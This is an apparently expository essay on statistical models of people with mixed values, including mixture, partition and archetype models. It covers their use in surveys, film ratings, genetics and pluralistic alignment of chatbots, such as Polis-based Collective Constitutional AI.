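Film ratings offer a test closer to consumer choice, with held-out data. Ding and colleagues tested their Mixed Membership Mallows Model, in which each comparison comes from a noisy version of one of K rankings, on MovieLens, a public collection of star ratings. They converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a film with four stars beats one with three, and ignored ties. They fitted the model to 4,000 users' ratings of the 200 most frequently rated films, then calculated the probability it gave to the remaining users' comparisons. It did better than their earlier model, whose rankings have no noise, at every K they tried.

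They also predicted individual ratings. To predict how many stars a user would give a film, they tried each number from one to five and worked out which comparisons it would create with films she had already rated. If she had given one film five stars and another two, then a guess of three would place the new film below the first and above the second. They chose the number of stars that made these comparisons most probable. The scores below are root-mean-square errors in stars, so lower is better:

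| Model | K = 10 | K = 15 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of rankings without noise | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.872 |
| Blend of noisy rankings | 0.851 | 0.830 | 0.824 |
| Matrix factorisation | 1.049 | 0.913 | 0.925 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.821 |
| Bayesian, rounded to whole stars | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.868 |

*Matrix factorisation* gives each user and each film a list of K numbers, which can be negative and needn't add up to one, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together. The Bayesian version averages over many plausible lists instead of using a single best fit, which makes it less likely to overfit the training data.

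At K = 20, the noisy blend comes within 0.003 stars of the best unrestricted model, although it predicts only whole stars. When the unrestricted model also predicts only whole stars, the blend is better by 0.044. Requiring weights to lie on the simplex therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly here. The two unrestricted models differ in accuracy by at least as much as any restricted model differs from an unrestricted one, so the fitting method matters too.

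These results do not show that users are blends, because all the models in the table let people vary continuously and Ding and colleagues included no latent class model. Their model improved on the earlier one because it added noise within each type, which would also help a partition model.

Comparisons derived from ratings are also artificial. Someone who rates 50 films provides up to 1,225 comparisons, but these contain only 50 judgements and can never contradict each other, so they can't test a switching model's prediction that people will contradict themselves. Ratings also differ from purchases, because people rate films after choosing to watch them and a rating costs nothing, whereas a shopper has to weigh how much she likes a product against its price.

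### A continuum without corners

Gormley found that a model placing voters in a continuous space of one or two dimensions also describes the Irish poll well. Gormley and Murphy regard the small number of dimensions as consistent with the small number of blocs. The result suggests that voters may differ by degree. A mixture model requires the stronger assumption that everyone lies between K extreme profiles.

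An analyst can easily satisfy that claim by moving the corners outwards until they enclose everyone. The corners are meaningful only if people gather near them or along the edges between them. If the population forms a round cloud, the types don't describe anyone because nobody is near a corner.

The 1983 estimates do place people near the corners. The Dirichlet parameters for the three profiles are about 0.46, 0.29 and 0.02, and when all the parameters are below 1, the distribution is densest at the corners. But a Dirichlet distribution can't represent two separate clusters inside the simplex, such as moderate liberals and moderate conservatives with few people in between, so an analyst who assumes one could miss such groups. Ding and colleagues' method for finding the rankings doesn't assume a Dirichlet distribution, but they did use one to predict film choices.

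### Beliefs that look like preferences

A survey can also divide people by what they believe instead of what they want. Gross and Manrique-Vallier point out that the three statements that most clearly separate their profiles describe how the United States is, not how it should be. They concern whether hard work gets people what they want, whether people who fail have themselves to blame, and whether chances are unequal. The profiles hardly differ on the ideal of equal opportunity. The probability of agreeing that society should do whatever is necessary to ensure it is 0.89 under the liberal profile and 0.82 under the conservative profile.

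Responses to some survey statements depend on both values and factual beliefs. One such statement is that the country would have many fewer problems if people were treated more equally. In the conservative profile, the probability of disagreeing with it is 0.37. But someone who values equal treatment might also disagree because she thinks people already receive it. A person whose answers look like a blend of the liberal and conservative profiles may therefore have one consistent set of values and an unusual combination of factual beliefs.

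The 2016 questions also mix preferences with judgements of fact. Eight of the 23 ask directly what the government or the news media should do, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Others ask for judgements of fact, such as how likely immigration is to take away jobs. The Irish rankings, the European policy priorities and the film ratings are closer to preferences, although even a ranking of candidates depends on what voters know. Derek Nally had little support in any bloc, which Gormley and Murphy attribute to his entering the Irish race only days before the poll.

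## What group labels and weights tell a reader

Partitions and mixtures can both mislead readers. A partition is easy to report because each group gets a name, a size and a short description, and readers can take in the whole population at a glance. A mixture has K extreme profiles and a weight vector for every person, which is harder to absorb but doesn't put moderates and extremists under one label.

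### Nine names for the American public

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has published a partition of Americans by political values nine times since 1987. The latest edition, Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026), uses answers to 30 questions from 10,357 adults surveyed in November 2025:

| Group | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Leftward Progressives | 7% |
| Loyal Liberals | 11% |
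| Left-Out Left | 12% |
| Order and Opportunity Left | 18% |
| Tuned-Out Middle | 9% |
| Pragmatic and Polite Right | 11% |
| Unconventional Right | 12% |
| Faith First Conservatives | 12% |
| No Apologies Right | 9% |

The two groups at each end of the table are highly ideological and overwhelmingly back one party. Together they make up 39% of adults, so a reader can quickly see that most Americans are in the middle groups, which are less clearly ideological or partisan. This would take longer to see in a table of 10,357 weight vectors.

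The names are less reliable than the sizes, because a name can describe only one or two traits. "Faith First Conservatives" suggests that religion sets this group apart from the No Apologies Right, but both groups are majority Christian. *Not red or blue*, a Straight Arrow news article about the typology, reports that even in the Tuned-Out Middle, 32% voted in 2024. It also reports that three-quarters of Leftward Progressives are "extremely comfortable" with transgender athletes competing against people of a different birth sex, compared with no more than a quarter of any other group. One in four Leftward Progressives gave a different answer even on this question, which separates them from the other groups unusually well.

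Short names can also mislead readers of mixture models. Gross and Manrique-Vallier use "liberal" and "conservative" as shorthand for their profiles from 1983. They write that a more accurate name for the conservative one might be "Individualist/Believers in Realized American Ideals", which they rejected as clumsy. A reader who sees only "conservative" would probably not guess that a person who fits this profile entirely is more likely to agree than disagree that ordinary people would lack many goods and services without government intervention.

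### People at the edge of a group

The political scientist Morris Fiorina told Straight Arrow that people at the edges of a group might have been placed in another one if Pew had asked a few different questions or they had been in a different mood. Suppose two groups' typical answers differ on 10 of the 30 questions, and each difference counts equally. Someone who sides with one group on six of the ten gets the same label as someone who sides with it on all ten, but would have gotten the other label if she had answered two of those six questions the other way.

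She may also care much more about the four questions on which she disagrees with her group. Pew Research Center's *About the Political Typology* explains that the online quiz, which uses 24 of the questions, ignores how strongly people feel about an issue. Someone who cares intensely about one or two issues can therefore be placed in a different group from the people who share her views on them.

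The published labels don't show who is near the boundary between two groups. A few people skipped questions, so Pew's analysts made ten versions of the data, each with the gaps filled in with plausible answers. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) describes how someone placed in Faith First in seven versions and No Apologies in three had a 70% chance of getting the Faith First label. This random choice reflects only the uncertainty from missing answers. Someone who answered every question has the same answers in all ten versions, so she always gets the same label, even if she is almost halfway between two groups.

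### Groups that change between editions

The 2021 and 2026 editions share no group names. "Solid Liberals" appears only from 2011 to 2017 in the list of names published with the full report (Pew Research Center, 2026). The number of groups has varied between seven and ten, not counting the "Bystanders", politically disengaged people whom some editions separated out at the start.

American politics and the survey's methods both changed over those four decades. Interviewers met people face to face in 1987, telephoned them from 1994 to 2017, and have mostly surveyed them online since. The questions changed too. Until 2017 Pew used k-means, a form of hard clustering that represents each group by its average. Since 2021 it has clustered people around each group's *medoid*, the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. To measure how much the public had changed, an analyst would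 need to ask the same questions in both years and sort everyone into one fixed set of groups.

Pew Research Center acknowledges that analysts' decisions can have a "dramatic impact" on any partition, though it adds that the versions it tried had many features in common. Two of its decisions make the groups look more distinct. It formed the groups using only registered voters and people who follow government at least some of the time, then assigned everyone else to the nearest group. It also stretched the scales of 12 questions with five possible answers, moving the middle answer further from the answers on both sides.

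Another decision was to *standardise* the answers, which means subtracting each question's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives every question the same overall influence, but it makes rare answers count for more. On a yes/no question that splits the public 90 to 10, two people who disagree are 1.7 times as far apart as on a question that splits it evenly. Without standardising, the distances would be equal. Neither choice is neutral, and a reader can't tell from the nine names which one was made.

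### Average members and extreme ones

A cluster centre describes a typical member of a group, while a corner of a mixture may describe someone more extreme than anybody in the data. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, developed a mixture method that keeps its corners, called *archetypes*, as close to real cases as it can. If person i's answers form a list of numbers xᵢ, the method chooses K archetypes z₁, …, z_K and everyone's weights to minimise

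Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Σₖ wᵢₖ zₖ‖²

Each person's weights lie on the simplex as usual, and each archetype must itself be a weighted average of people in the data.

With one archetype (K = 1), the best archetype is the average person. Cutler and Breiman prove that with more than one, the best archetypes lie on the boundary of the data's convex hull, as long as there are fewer archetypes than data points on that boundary. An archetype can still be an average of several people on the boundary and match none of them. PAL and LoRe don't require their types to be averages of real people, so those types can lie outside the hull, and sometimes the data don't determine how far outside.

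One of Cutler and Breiman's examples uses six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers, which the army collected to design face masks. For comparison, they tried principal components, which allow negative weights, and got patterns in which some distances between points on the head were negative. Restricting the weights to the simplex made the results easier to interpret here, since every archetype was a possible head. In another example, on air pollution in Los Angeles, one of three archetypes was clearly a hot summer day with high ozone, but Cutler and Breiman found the other two harder to interpret.

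Corners are also more sensitive than centres to unusual people. Suppose 1,000 people have ideal lengths between −1 and +1, in two equal groups centred on −0.6 and +0.6, and someone with an ideal length of +3 joins the data. The centre of the longer-preferring group moves by about 0.005, but the archetype at +1 moves to +3. A person at +1, who used to be 100% Thorough, is now described as an even blend of the archetypes at −1 and +3, although her ideal length hasn't changed.

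### How the units change the weights

In models that average rewards, a weight also depends on the units of each type's reward. Suppose a person's reward is half A and half B, and an analyst switches to units that make B's numbers four times larger. To keep her ranking of the responses, the weight on B must fall to a quarter of what it was, from 0.5 to 0.125. Weights have to add up to one, so the analyst divides 0.5 and 0.125 by their sum and gets 0.8 and 0.2:

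| Response | A | B | 0.5A + 0.5B | B in new units | 0.8A + 0.2B in new units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| second | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 2.4 |
| third | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 12 | 4.0 |

The person who was half B is now 20% B, although her ranking is the same in both versions. In general, a weight of w on A becomes w / (w + (1 − w)/4), which is above one half whenever w is above 0.2. If the original weights on A were spread evenly from 0 to 1, half the population would be mainly A before the change and 80% after it.

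The new rewards are all 1.6 times the old ones, so a Bradley–Terry model predicts more consistent choices. The probability of picking the first response over the second rises from 0.62 to 0.69. An analyst can undo this by giving each person her own scale, which measures how consistently she chooses. The old and new rewards then fit any data equally well. LoRe has no personal scale, so people's choices help determine the units of its rewards. But a type then has larger rewards when people close to it choose more consistently, and a blended person needs less weight on that type for it to have the same influence on her rewards.

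Chen and colleagues say the weights in PAL represent each user's individuality. In PAL-B, the weights average directions that can differ in length, so the units problem applies. That problem doesn't arise when a model averages ideal points, because all the types share one space. It also doesn't arise in a switching model, because the weights are probabilities.

The usual remedy is to *normalise*, for instance by dividing each type's reward by its standard deviation over a reference set of responses. Each weight then measures how much a typical difference under that type matters to her. This assumes that typical differences under A and B are comparable and that the reference set is the right one. If A and B vary equally over the set, she stays at 50/50. If B scores many of the responses nearly alike, so that its standard deviation is a quarter of A's, normalising makes B's numbers four times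 larger relative to A's, and she is back at 80/20. An analyst who reports normalised weights should therefore name the reference set.

A researcher could also report how often the person is expected to side with profile A and how often with profile B, on a list of pairs where the two disagree. This measure has no units. It still depends on the list, but readers can look at the pairs.

### What ancestry plots can hide

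Population geneticists have used mixture models for longer than AI developers, and have identified ways the models can be misread. The programs STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE treat each piece of a person's DNA as coming from one of K source populations, much as a switching model treats answers. They summarise each person's DNA as a coloured bar showing the share from each source. This works well for African Americans, because most of their ancestors 500 years ago belonged to one of two long-separated populations.

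Lawson, van Dorp and Falush (2018), in *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots*, simulated three different histories of a population they call P2:

- P2 is a recent mixture of three sampled populations, in shares of 50%, 35% and 15%.
- P2 is an even mixture of one sampled population and a "ghost" population from which nobody was sampled.
- P2 has no mixed ancestry. It split from a sister population, which then shrank drastically and became genetically distinctive.

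ADMIXTURE produced almost identical bars for all three histories, but only the first fits the model, so a reader who took the bars literally would be wrong about the other two. This has happened with real data. Two research teams tentatively concluded from such plots that blacksmiths and cultivators among the Ari of Ethiopia came from different ancestral sources. Later analyses by van Dorp and co-authors indicated that the two groups were once one people, and that the blacksmiths' population had been very small for a time, probably because others marginalised them.

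The weights also depend on who is in the sample. In genetic data on many Melanesians, some East Asians and only one European group, the French, the model represented the French as a blend of East Asian and Melanesian for every K from 2 to 9. A small group with its own preferences could also appear as a blend of two larger groups. A type isn't necessarily real just because some people have all their weight on it. Lawson and colleagues explain that if everyone in a group is mixed, the model usually shifts its estimate of the source population to include the part of the mixture they share.

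Researchers can tell the histories apart by checking what the model leaves unexplained. In the recent mixture, two members of P2 have the same source at a given place in their DNA only about 40% of the time (0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15²). In the other two histories, members of P2 resemble each other more than the bars imply.

The same check works for preferences. Suppose some people want short answers to factual questions and long answers when they ask for advice. If they ask equal numbers of each, they choose the short answer half the time, so a model with only the Brief and Thorough profiles would represent them as even blends. Two of these people would agree on a given choice between short and long 96% of the time if they follow their rule as consistently as Brief and Thorough follow theirs, while two real even blends would agree 50% of the time. An analyst can therefore spot the missing type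 by comparing people with similar weights, provided they answered the same questions or the same kinds of question. Lawson and colleagues warn that the signal may disappear when there are few genetic markers. Most preference datasets have only a few answers per person, so the analyst would need to pool many pairs of people.

### Checks to ask for

Before relying on labels or weights, a reader should ask the analyst for the following:

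- *Results from many random starts.* When Cutler and Breiman ran their method 500 times on the Swiss heads, every run found the best solution for two archetypes. For three, four and five archetypes, 27%, 51% and 73% of runs got stuck in a worse one. At a failure rate of 73%, five starts would all fail about 21% of the time, and it takes 15 to bring that below 1%.
- *Results from resampled data.* The analyst refits the model to random subsets of people, and counts how often two people who shared a group still share one. With nine groups of the sizes in Pew's table, two people picked at random share a group about 12% of the time, so agreement has to be far above that. Pew ran each of its models several times, but its appendix gives no figure for how many people changed groups. For a mixture, the analyst should show how far the corners move.
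- *Uncertainty for each person.* A latent class model should come with the share of each group whose membership probability is above, say, 90%. Clustering has no such probabilities, but the analyst can compare each person's distance to her own centre with her distance to the next nearest. Weights need an interval.
- *Held-out fit for each group.* If a model predicts 75% of answers for nine-tenths of people and 50% for the rest, the average is a respectable 72.5%, although the minority would do as well with a coin. Pew could run this test on its own groups, because it can link its respondents to their answers in other surveys. It should report separately on the less engaged people whom it left out when forming the groups. Party alone is a sensible rival, since the political scientist James Druckman doubts that such fine distinctions help explain votes in a two-party system.
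- *Results for other values of K.* Gross and Manrique-Vallier's two main profiles hardly changed between K = 3 and K = 5, which is reassuring. Archetypes can all change when the analyst adds another. Lawson and colleagues argue that real populations have no true K, and that seeing many versions makes it easier to find one that supports what the reader already believed. The analyst should therefore also explain why she chose the K she reports.

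### Whether people recognise themselves

None of these checks involves asking people whether the model describes them well. In explaining its quiz, Pew reports no test of whether people think their assigned group fits them. Asking them would be a weak test, though, because many people will accept a vague and fairly flattering description that would suit almost anyone.

A better test would show each person two unnamed descriptions, one of her own group and one of the next nearest, and ask which is more like her. If the labels carry no information, people will pick their own group half the time. About 190 people are enough to detect a true rate of 60%. For a mixture, the analyst could show a person the choices that someone with her weights would make in ten cases, next to the choices of someone with different weights. Asking about the percentages directly would be a poor test, since nobody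 can say whether she is 80% A without knowing the units.

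## How each model treats people with mixed values

Four people could each get weights of 50% Brief and 50% Thorough for different reasons:

- Anna likes detail but resents the time it takes to read, and she knows how much of one she will trade for the other.
- Ben wants short responses at work and long ones at home.
- Carla sees the appeal of both and hasn't made up her mind.
- Dev thinks medium-length responses are best, and doesn't regard them as a compromise.

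A partition model with only two types must assign each of the four people to Brief or Thorough. A mixture model can place them all between the two types, but each way of blending describes only some of them correctly. Averaging rewards suits Anna because she adds up gains and losses. A switching model suits Ben if the analyst doesn't know where he is when he asks. If the analyst does know, she can predict his choices better by letting his weights depend on the place. Averaging ideal points suits Dev, provided his other tastes also lie between those of the two types. If he likes formal responses and neither type does, he needs a type of his own.

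No single weight vector describes Carla. A weight of 0.5 would mean that she gives the two types exactly equal importance, which she hasn't decided. A membership probability of 0.5 doesn't describe her either, because it would mean that she already belongs to one type and the analyst doesn't know which.

People's choices don't always show which of these cases applies. If liking falls with squared distance, Anna and Dev choose identically, and both Ben and Carla may contradict themselves when asked twice. Recording where Ben is would reveal his pattern. It may be simplest to ask Carla whether she feels torn. Jason Gainous compares ways of measuring ambivalence about social welfare policy and distinguishes measures that ask people whether they feel torn from measures that detect conflict indirectly.

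Carla may also just need more information. *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (1997) distinguishes uncertainty from ambivalence, which comes from incommensurable choices and doesn't change with more information. An analyst could therefore tell Carla more about what each kind of response contains and see whether her answers become more consistent.

### Choosing before the conflict is resolved

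The philosopher Isaac Levi discussed people in Carla's position in *Hard Choices* (1986). Suppose she is choosing between three jobs and cares about pay and usefulness:

| Job | Pay | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 10 | 0 |
| charity | 0 | 10 |
| civil service | 6 | 6 |

She could resolve her conflict by adopting any weighted average of the two scores. Levi argued that until she does, she should treat every weighted average as permissible, because ruling some out would assume part of the answer. She may then take any job that is best under at least one of them. The bank is best when the weight on pay is above 0.6, the charity when it is below 0.4, and the civil service in between, so she may take any of the three. If the civil service scored only 4 on both values, no weight would make it best, and Levi's rule would exclude it.

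A 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi gives one reason to consider only weighted averages. If each value and the resolution rank gambles by expected score, and the resolution keeps every ranking that all the values share, then the resolution must be a weighted sum of the values.

Levi's permissible weights form the same simplex as in a mixture model, but he represents Carla by the whole simplex, while a mixture model represents her by one point in it. If her fitted weight is 0.5, the mixture model predicts that the civil service is her most probable choice. On Levi's account, nothing favours it unless she brings in a further consideration, such as avoiding a very low score on either value.

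Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause took a different approach in a 1986 essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. They treated one person as having several orderings of the options, one for each point of view, so that she faces the same problem as a committee. Kenneth Arrow had proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining orderings can do all of the following:

- work for any set of orderings
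- always produce a complete and transitive ranking
- respect unanimous agreement
- rank each pair using only how the orderings rank that pair
- prevent any single ordering from deciding everything

Each model violates one of these requirements when applied to a person with several orderings. In a partition model, one ordering determines the whole result. Averaging rewards uses the sizes of the reward differences as well as the orderings, so the types' rewards must be in comparable units. A switching model has a ranking behind each answer the person gives, but no overall ranking for her.

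Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that some comparisons have no exact weights. In one of her examples, a person judges that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of tea. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but still not better than the coffee. If the coffee and the original tea were exactly equal, the more fragrant tea would have to taste better than the coffee. Chang explains this by proposing that the coffee and tea are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

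A range of weights would produce the same pattern, because the improved tea could beat the coffee under some weights but not others. On Levi's account, the person has an unresolved conflict, but on Chang's, she may have finished comparing the drinks and correctly concluded that they are on a par.

A Bradley–Terry model can't represent parity. If someone picks the improved tea over the original 73% of the time and splits evenly between the original and the coffee, the model predicts that she will also pick the improved tea over the coffee 73% of the time. If she splits evenly between those two as well, the prediction is wrong. This wouldn't prove parity, though, because people may find two teas easier to compare than a tea and a coffee, which would make their answers about the teas less noisy.

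### When one value always comes first

Some people don't trade their values off at all. Suppose Elena always picks the more accurate response, however long it is, and lets brevity decide only when two responses are equally accurate. A mixture model would represent her with a weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on brevity, giving one response a lead over another of

w × (difference in accuracy) + (1 − w) × (difference in brevity)

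If w is 0.99, a response that is 0.01 points more accurate but one point worse on brevity loses, because it gains 0.0099 for accuracy and loses 0.01 for brevity. Any other weight below 1 also fails if accuracy can differ by small enough amounts. A weight of 1 fails because brevity can't break ties. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that if both qualities vary continuously, no reward function of any form can represent strict priority.

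Fixed weights can reproduce Elena's ranking when the scores are coarse. If accuracy comes in whole points and brevity runs from 0 to 10, any weight on accuracy above 10/11 is enough. But with a weight of 0.92, a response that is one point more accurate and ten points less brief leads by only 0.12. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that lead gives her a 53% chance of picking it, though she always does. Multiplying all her rewards by 40 raises this to 99%, but a model like LoRe has no separate scale for each person that would allow this. Types defined as rankings of a fixed list of items avoid the problem, because a ranking can put every more accurate response above every less accurate one.

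### What apparent moderates want

Political scientists have long debated how to interpret people whose answers put them in the middle. In a 1992 article, Stanley Feldman and John Zaller examined the reasons people gave for their views on welfare in a 1987 pilot survey. They reported that most people had reasons on both sides, and that supporters of the welfare state were more conflicted than opponents because many supporters also valued individual effort and limited government. A person can see reasons on both sides and still have decided how to weigh them, as Anna has.

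Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, tested whether people with middling ideology scores want moderate policies. He offered people seven policies on each of 12 issues. Two were the typical positions of the two parties, one was a moderate policy between them, and four were more extreme than either party's position. On the typical issue, 18% of people chose the moderate policy and about 45% chose one of the four extreme ones. People with middling scores on a separate set of 21 yes/no questions were no more likely than others to prefer moderate policies. Many had very liberal views on some issues and very conservative views on others, which averaged out to a middling score.

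These mixed answers partly reflected stable views. When Broockman surveyed 515 people twice, their two answers on the same issue had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.13 for answers on different issues. A partition or switching model with one liberal and one conservative type can't explain this gap if the types differ about equally on every issue, because it predicts that a person's answers to the same question are no more closely related than her answers to different questions. Neither model can represent someone who is reliably liberal on health care and reliably conservative on immigration. More types would help, but a model might need a great many to cover the ways people combine positions on twelve issues.

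Averaging each person's answers into one ideology score can mislead a politician who represents people with mixed values. In an example like one of Broockman's, five voters each take the liberal side on three of five issues, and three of the five voters are liberal on each issue. A politician who takes the liberal side on every issue agrees with the majority each time, but her score is more liberal than every voter's. To match their score, she would have to oppose the majority on two issues.

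Gross and Manrique-Vallier expected political leaders to belong almost wholly to one profile and most citizens to combine several. Broockman's survey of state legislators supports the expectation about leaders, because legislators to the left of their party on one issue tended to be to its left on others. The survey used a convenience sample, so it may not represent legislators in general.

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, found more genuine moderates. They divided 285,485 survey respondents into three classes:

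| Class | How members answer | Share | Range across eight surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsian | according to a position on one left–right line | 72.8% | 62–82% |
| Conversian | with a probability for each question that all members share | 20.7% | 14–32% |
| Inattentive | 50/50 on every question | 6.5% | 1–10% |

The names Downsian and Conversian refer to Anthony Downs and Philip Converse, who wrote about how voters think. The model is an unusual latent class model because its Downsian class contains a continuum of people. At most positions near the centre of the line, slightly more than half of the people placed there are Downsians.

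One check used two minimum-wage questions from a survey with 133 policy questions. People the model placed in the middle of the Downsian class were especially likely to oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15. Dev would answer this way if his views on wages were like his views on length. Fowler and colleagues also found that moderate Downsians took unpopular positions less often than liberal or conservative Downsians on questions that were not used to fit the model.

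The published shares are much less convincing. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, point out that all Conversians must have the same profile. If that profile is liberal on economic questions and conservative on social ones, the class can't also describe people with the opposite combination. The model tends to put those people near the middle of the Downsian class, because that class is a line of positions, which can come close to more people than the Conversian class's single point can.

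Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 15,000 people with views in 15 policy areas. For a third of them, views in one area were unrelated to views in any other. The model put 75% of these people in the Downsian class, and 44% of them in its moderate part. Among people whose views followed a single line, 18% ended up in the moderate part. In another test, they generated everyone's answers from one process with the same correlations as the real surveys, and the model still reported about the same share of Downsians. The 72.8% Downsian share therefore can't be taken as a count of people with a distinct way of thinking.

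Any partition that puts everyone who fits nowhere else into a single type can have this problem, since those people may have little in common. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend asking the same people each question several times and offering several policies on each issue, including moderate ones. Repeating the questions would distinguish stable unusual views from noise, and the extra options would distinguish Dev from someone who holds extreme views from both sides.

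In a more recent and more open-ended survey, Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party and used a language model to cluster the answers, as reported in the political newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026). Most self-described moderates fell into left-wing, right-wing, affordability-focused or anti-system camps instead of centrist ones, which suggests few of them want a centrist party. But the clustering puts each description in one camp, so a person who wants both left-wing economic policies and political reform may appear under only one of them.

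### What forced assignment costs

When liking falls with squared distance, the cost of assigning someone to a group is easy to calculate. Suppose people's ideal lengths range from −1 to +1 and the analyst divides this range into K equal groups, each receiving the length at its centre. Each group is 2/K wide, so nobody is more than 1/K from the centre and the largest loss is

(1/K)² = 1/K²

With two groups, the centres are at −0.5 and +0.5, and Dev loses 0.25 whichever group he joins. With five groups, the largest loss is 0.04. If people are spread evenly along the range, the average loss is a third of the largest.

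If people differ only in the length they prefer, five groups keep the largest loss to 0.04. With ten independent qualities, five groups on each would take 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million groups, and the largest loss would be ten times 0.04, or 0.4. A more efficient arrangement needs fewer groups, but comparing volumes shows that keeping the largest loss to 0.4 takes at least about 39,000. The number of groups needed grows exponentially with the number of qualities. Real populations don't include every possible combination of preferences, so an analyst can often use far fewer groups, but these fit people with rare combinations less well.

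A mixture model represents a person's values without error if they lie inside the convex hull of the group profiles, meaning they are a weighted average of those profiles, and the weights are exact. But when people differ in many ways, including everyone in the hull requires either a great many profiles or profiles far more extreme than the people themselves.

For people outside the hull, the advantage of blending depends on where their ideals lie. The person with an ideal length of +2 loses 1 under both models. Suppose another person likes medium length and a formality of 0.5, while both types have an ideal formality of 0. She loses 0.25 under the even blend, all of it on formality, and 1.25 if she is assigned to either type.

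Estimating the weights from few answers can cancel the advantage of blending. If the standard error in Dev's weight is 0.2, the standard error in his ideal length is 0.4 and his expected loss is about 0.16. That is less than his loss of 0.25 when he is assigned to one of two groups, but about twice the average loss of 0.083 across everyone in those groups. The partition can therefore have a lower average loss across the population even though it increases Dev's loss.

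A medium response is one step from what Ben wants, whether he is at work or at home, so he always loses 1. With a short response, he loses nothing at work and 4 at home, an average of 2 if he asks equally often in both places. If the developer doesn't know where he is, a medium response is best on average, although Ben never wants one. Knowing where he is would remove the loss. Anna also loses 1 from a medium response if her reward is the average of the two types' rewards, but no other response would suit her better.

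A chatbot could ask users questions before assigning them to groups. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models two clusters of users with opposite preferences on a list of yes/no features. Each user differs from her cluster on each feature with some probability. The chatbot asks about a few features, decides which cluster the user probably belongs to, and guesses the rest from that cluster's preferences. The user's score is the number of features, minus the number of questions she answered, minus the number of wrong guesses.

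In an example with ten features, two clusters of equal size and a 20% chance that a user departs from her cluster on each feature, asking one question gives the highest average score, about 6.1. A user who matches her cluster on everything then scores 9, while a user with five features from each cluster scores 4, because five of the chatbot's nine guesses are wrong. If the chatbot asks five questions, they score 5 and about 1.8, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.2. The mixed user gets a better result because the chatbot makes fewer wrong guesses, but both users are worse off once the effort of answering is counted. Park, Donahue and Raghavan conclude that a designer who cares more about inequality should ask more questions.

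### Whose agreement counts

Grouping also affects who has a say when a developer looks for rules that everybody can accept. Polis, an online discussion platform, lets participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. It sorts the participants into a few opinion groups according to their votes. It can then rank statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies together the estimated rates of agreement in the groups. With two groups, A and B, the score is

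P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

A small adjustment keeps the rates from reaching exactly 0 or 1 when there are few votes.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis for *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers used group-aware consensus to select principles for a public "constitution", then trained a language model to follow it. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had added a principle on disability rights from this exercise to Claude 3's constitution. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 was mainly the work of its own staff.

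The argument for grouping is that it protects minorities whose views an average would hide. Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. Everyone in A agrees with one statement, but only 10% of B do. Overall support is 91%, but the group-aware score, which multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, is only about 0.10. Another statement has 80% support in both groups and scores 0.64, so it ranks above the first despite its lower overall support. The product behaves somewhat like the max-min rule in MaxMin-RLHF, since low agreement in any group keeps the score low.

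People who fit neither group don't get this protection. Suppose A and B each have 450 firm members, and another 100 people share views of their own. If the software splits those 100 evenly between the groups, two statements could fare as follows:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| agreement among firm members of A and B | 90% | 80% |
| agreement among the other 100 | 0% | 100% |
| score with two groups | 0.66 | 0.67 |
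| score with the 100 as a third group | about 0.01 | 0.63 |

With two groups, the two statements score almost the same, even though the 100 people with mixed values all reject one and accept the other. If they formed a third group, they could effectively veto the statement they reject. Replacing group labels with blend weights wouldn't help, because counting each of the 100 as half a member of A and half a member of B would leave the two-group scores unchanged.

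This matters less for Anna and Ben than for Dev. Anna's and Ben's chances of agreeing with a statement lie between those of the two groups, so a statement that both groups strongly support will usually suit them too. Dev may reject a statement that both groups accept. For example, Brief and Thorough people could both agree that "The chatbot should stop giving medium-length answers", but those are the only answers Dev likes. Carla may pass on many statements. If passes count in the total number of votes, each of her passes lowers the rate of agreement as much as an objection would.

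More groups would give people like Dev more say, but would also make agreement harder. If agreement is 90% in every group, the score is 0.81 with two groups and 0.35 with ten. If each person had their own group, any single objection would be nearly a veto. The number of groups determines how small a minority can block a statement. Measuring how well the groups fit the votes doesn't determine how small that minority should be.

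In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a way to choose responses without opinion groups. Each participant gets their own reward model, as in LoRe, except that the weights can be negative. A jury selected from these models ranks possible responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Dev's model can rank medium responses highest, provided the shared reward functions can represent his taste.

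A jury can also fail to reflect minority views. If 5% of people share Dev's view and 12 jurors are chosen at random, there is a 54% chance that none of them holds it. Even if one does, the others can outvote that juror. Freedman leaves better ways of choosing jurors to future work. Her trial, which simulated people from different centuries, drew equal numbers from each period, so it still used groups to make sure that each was represented.
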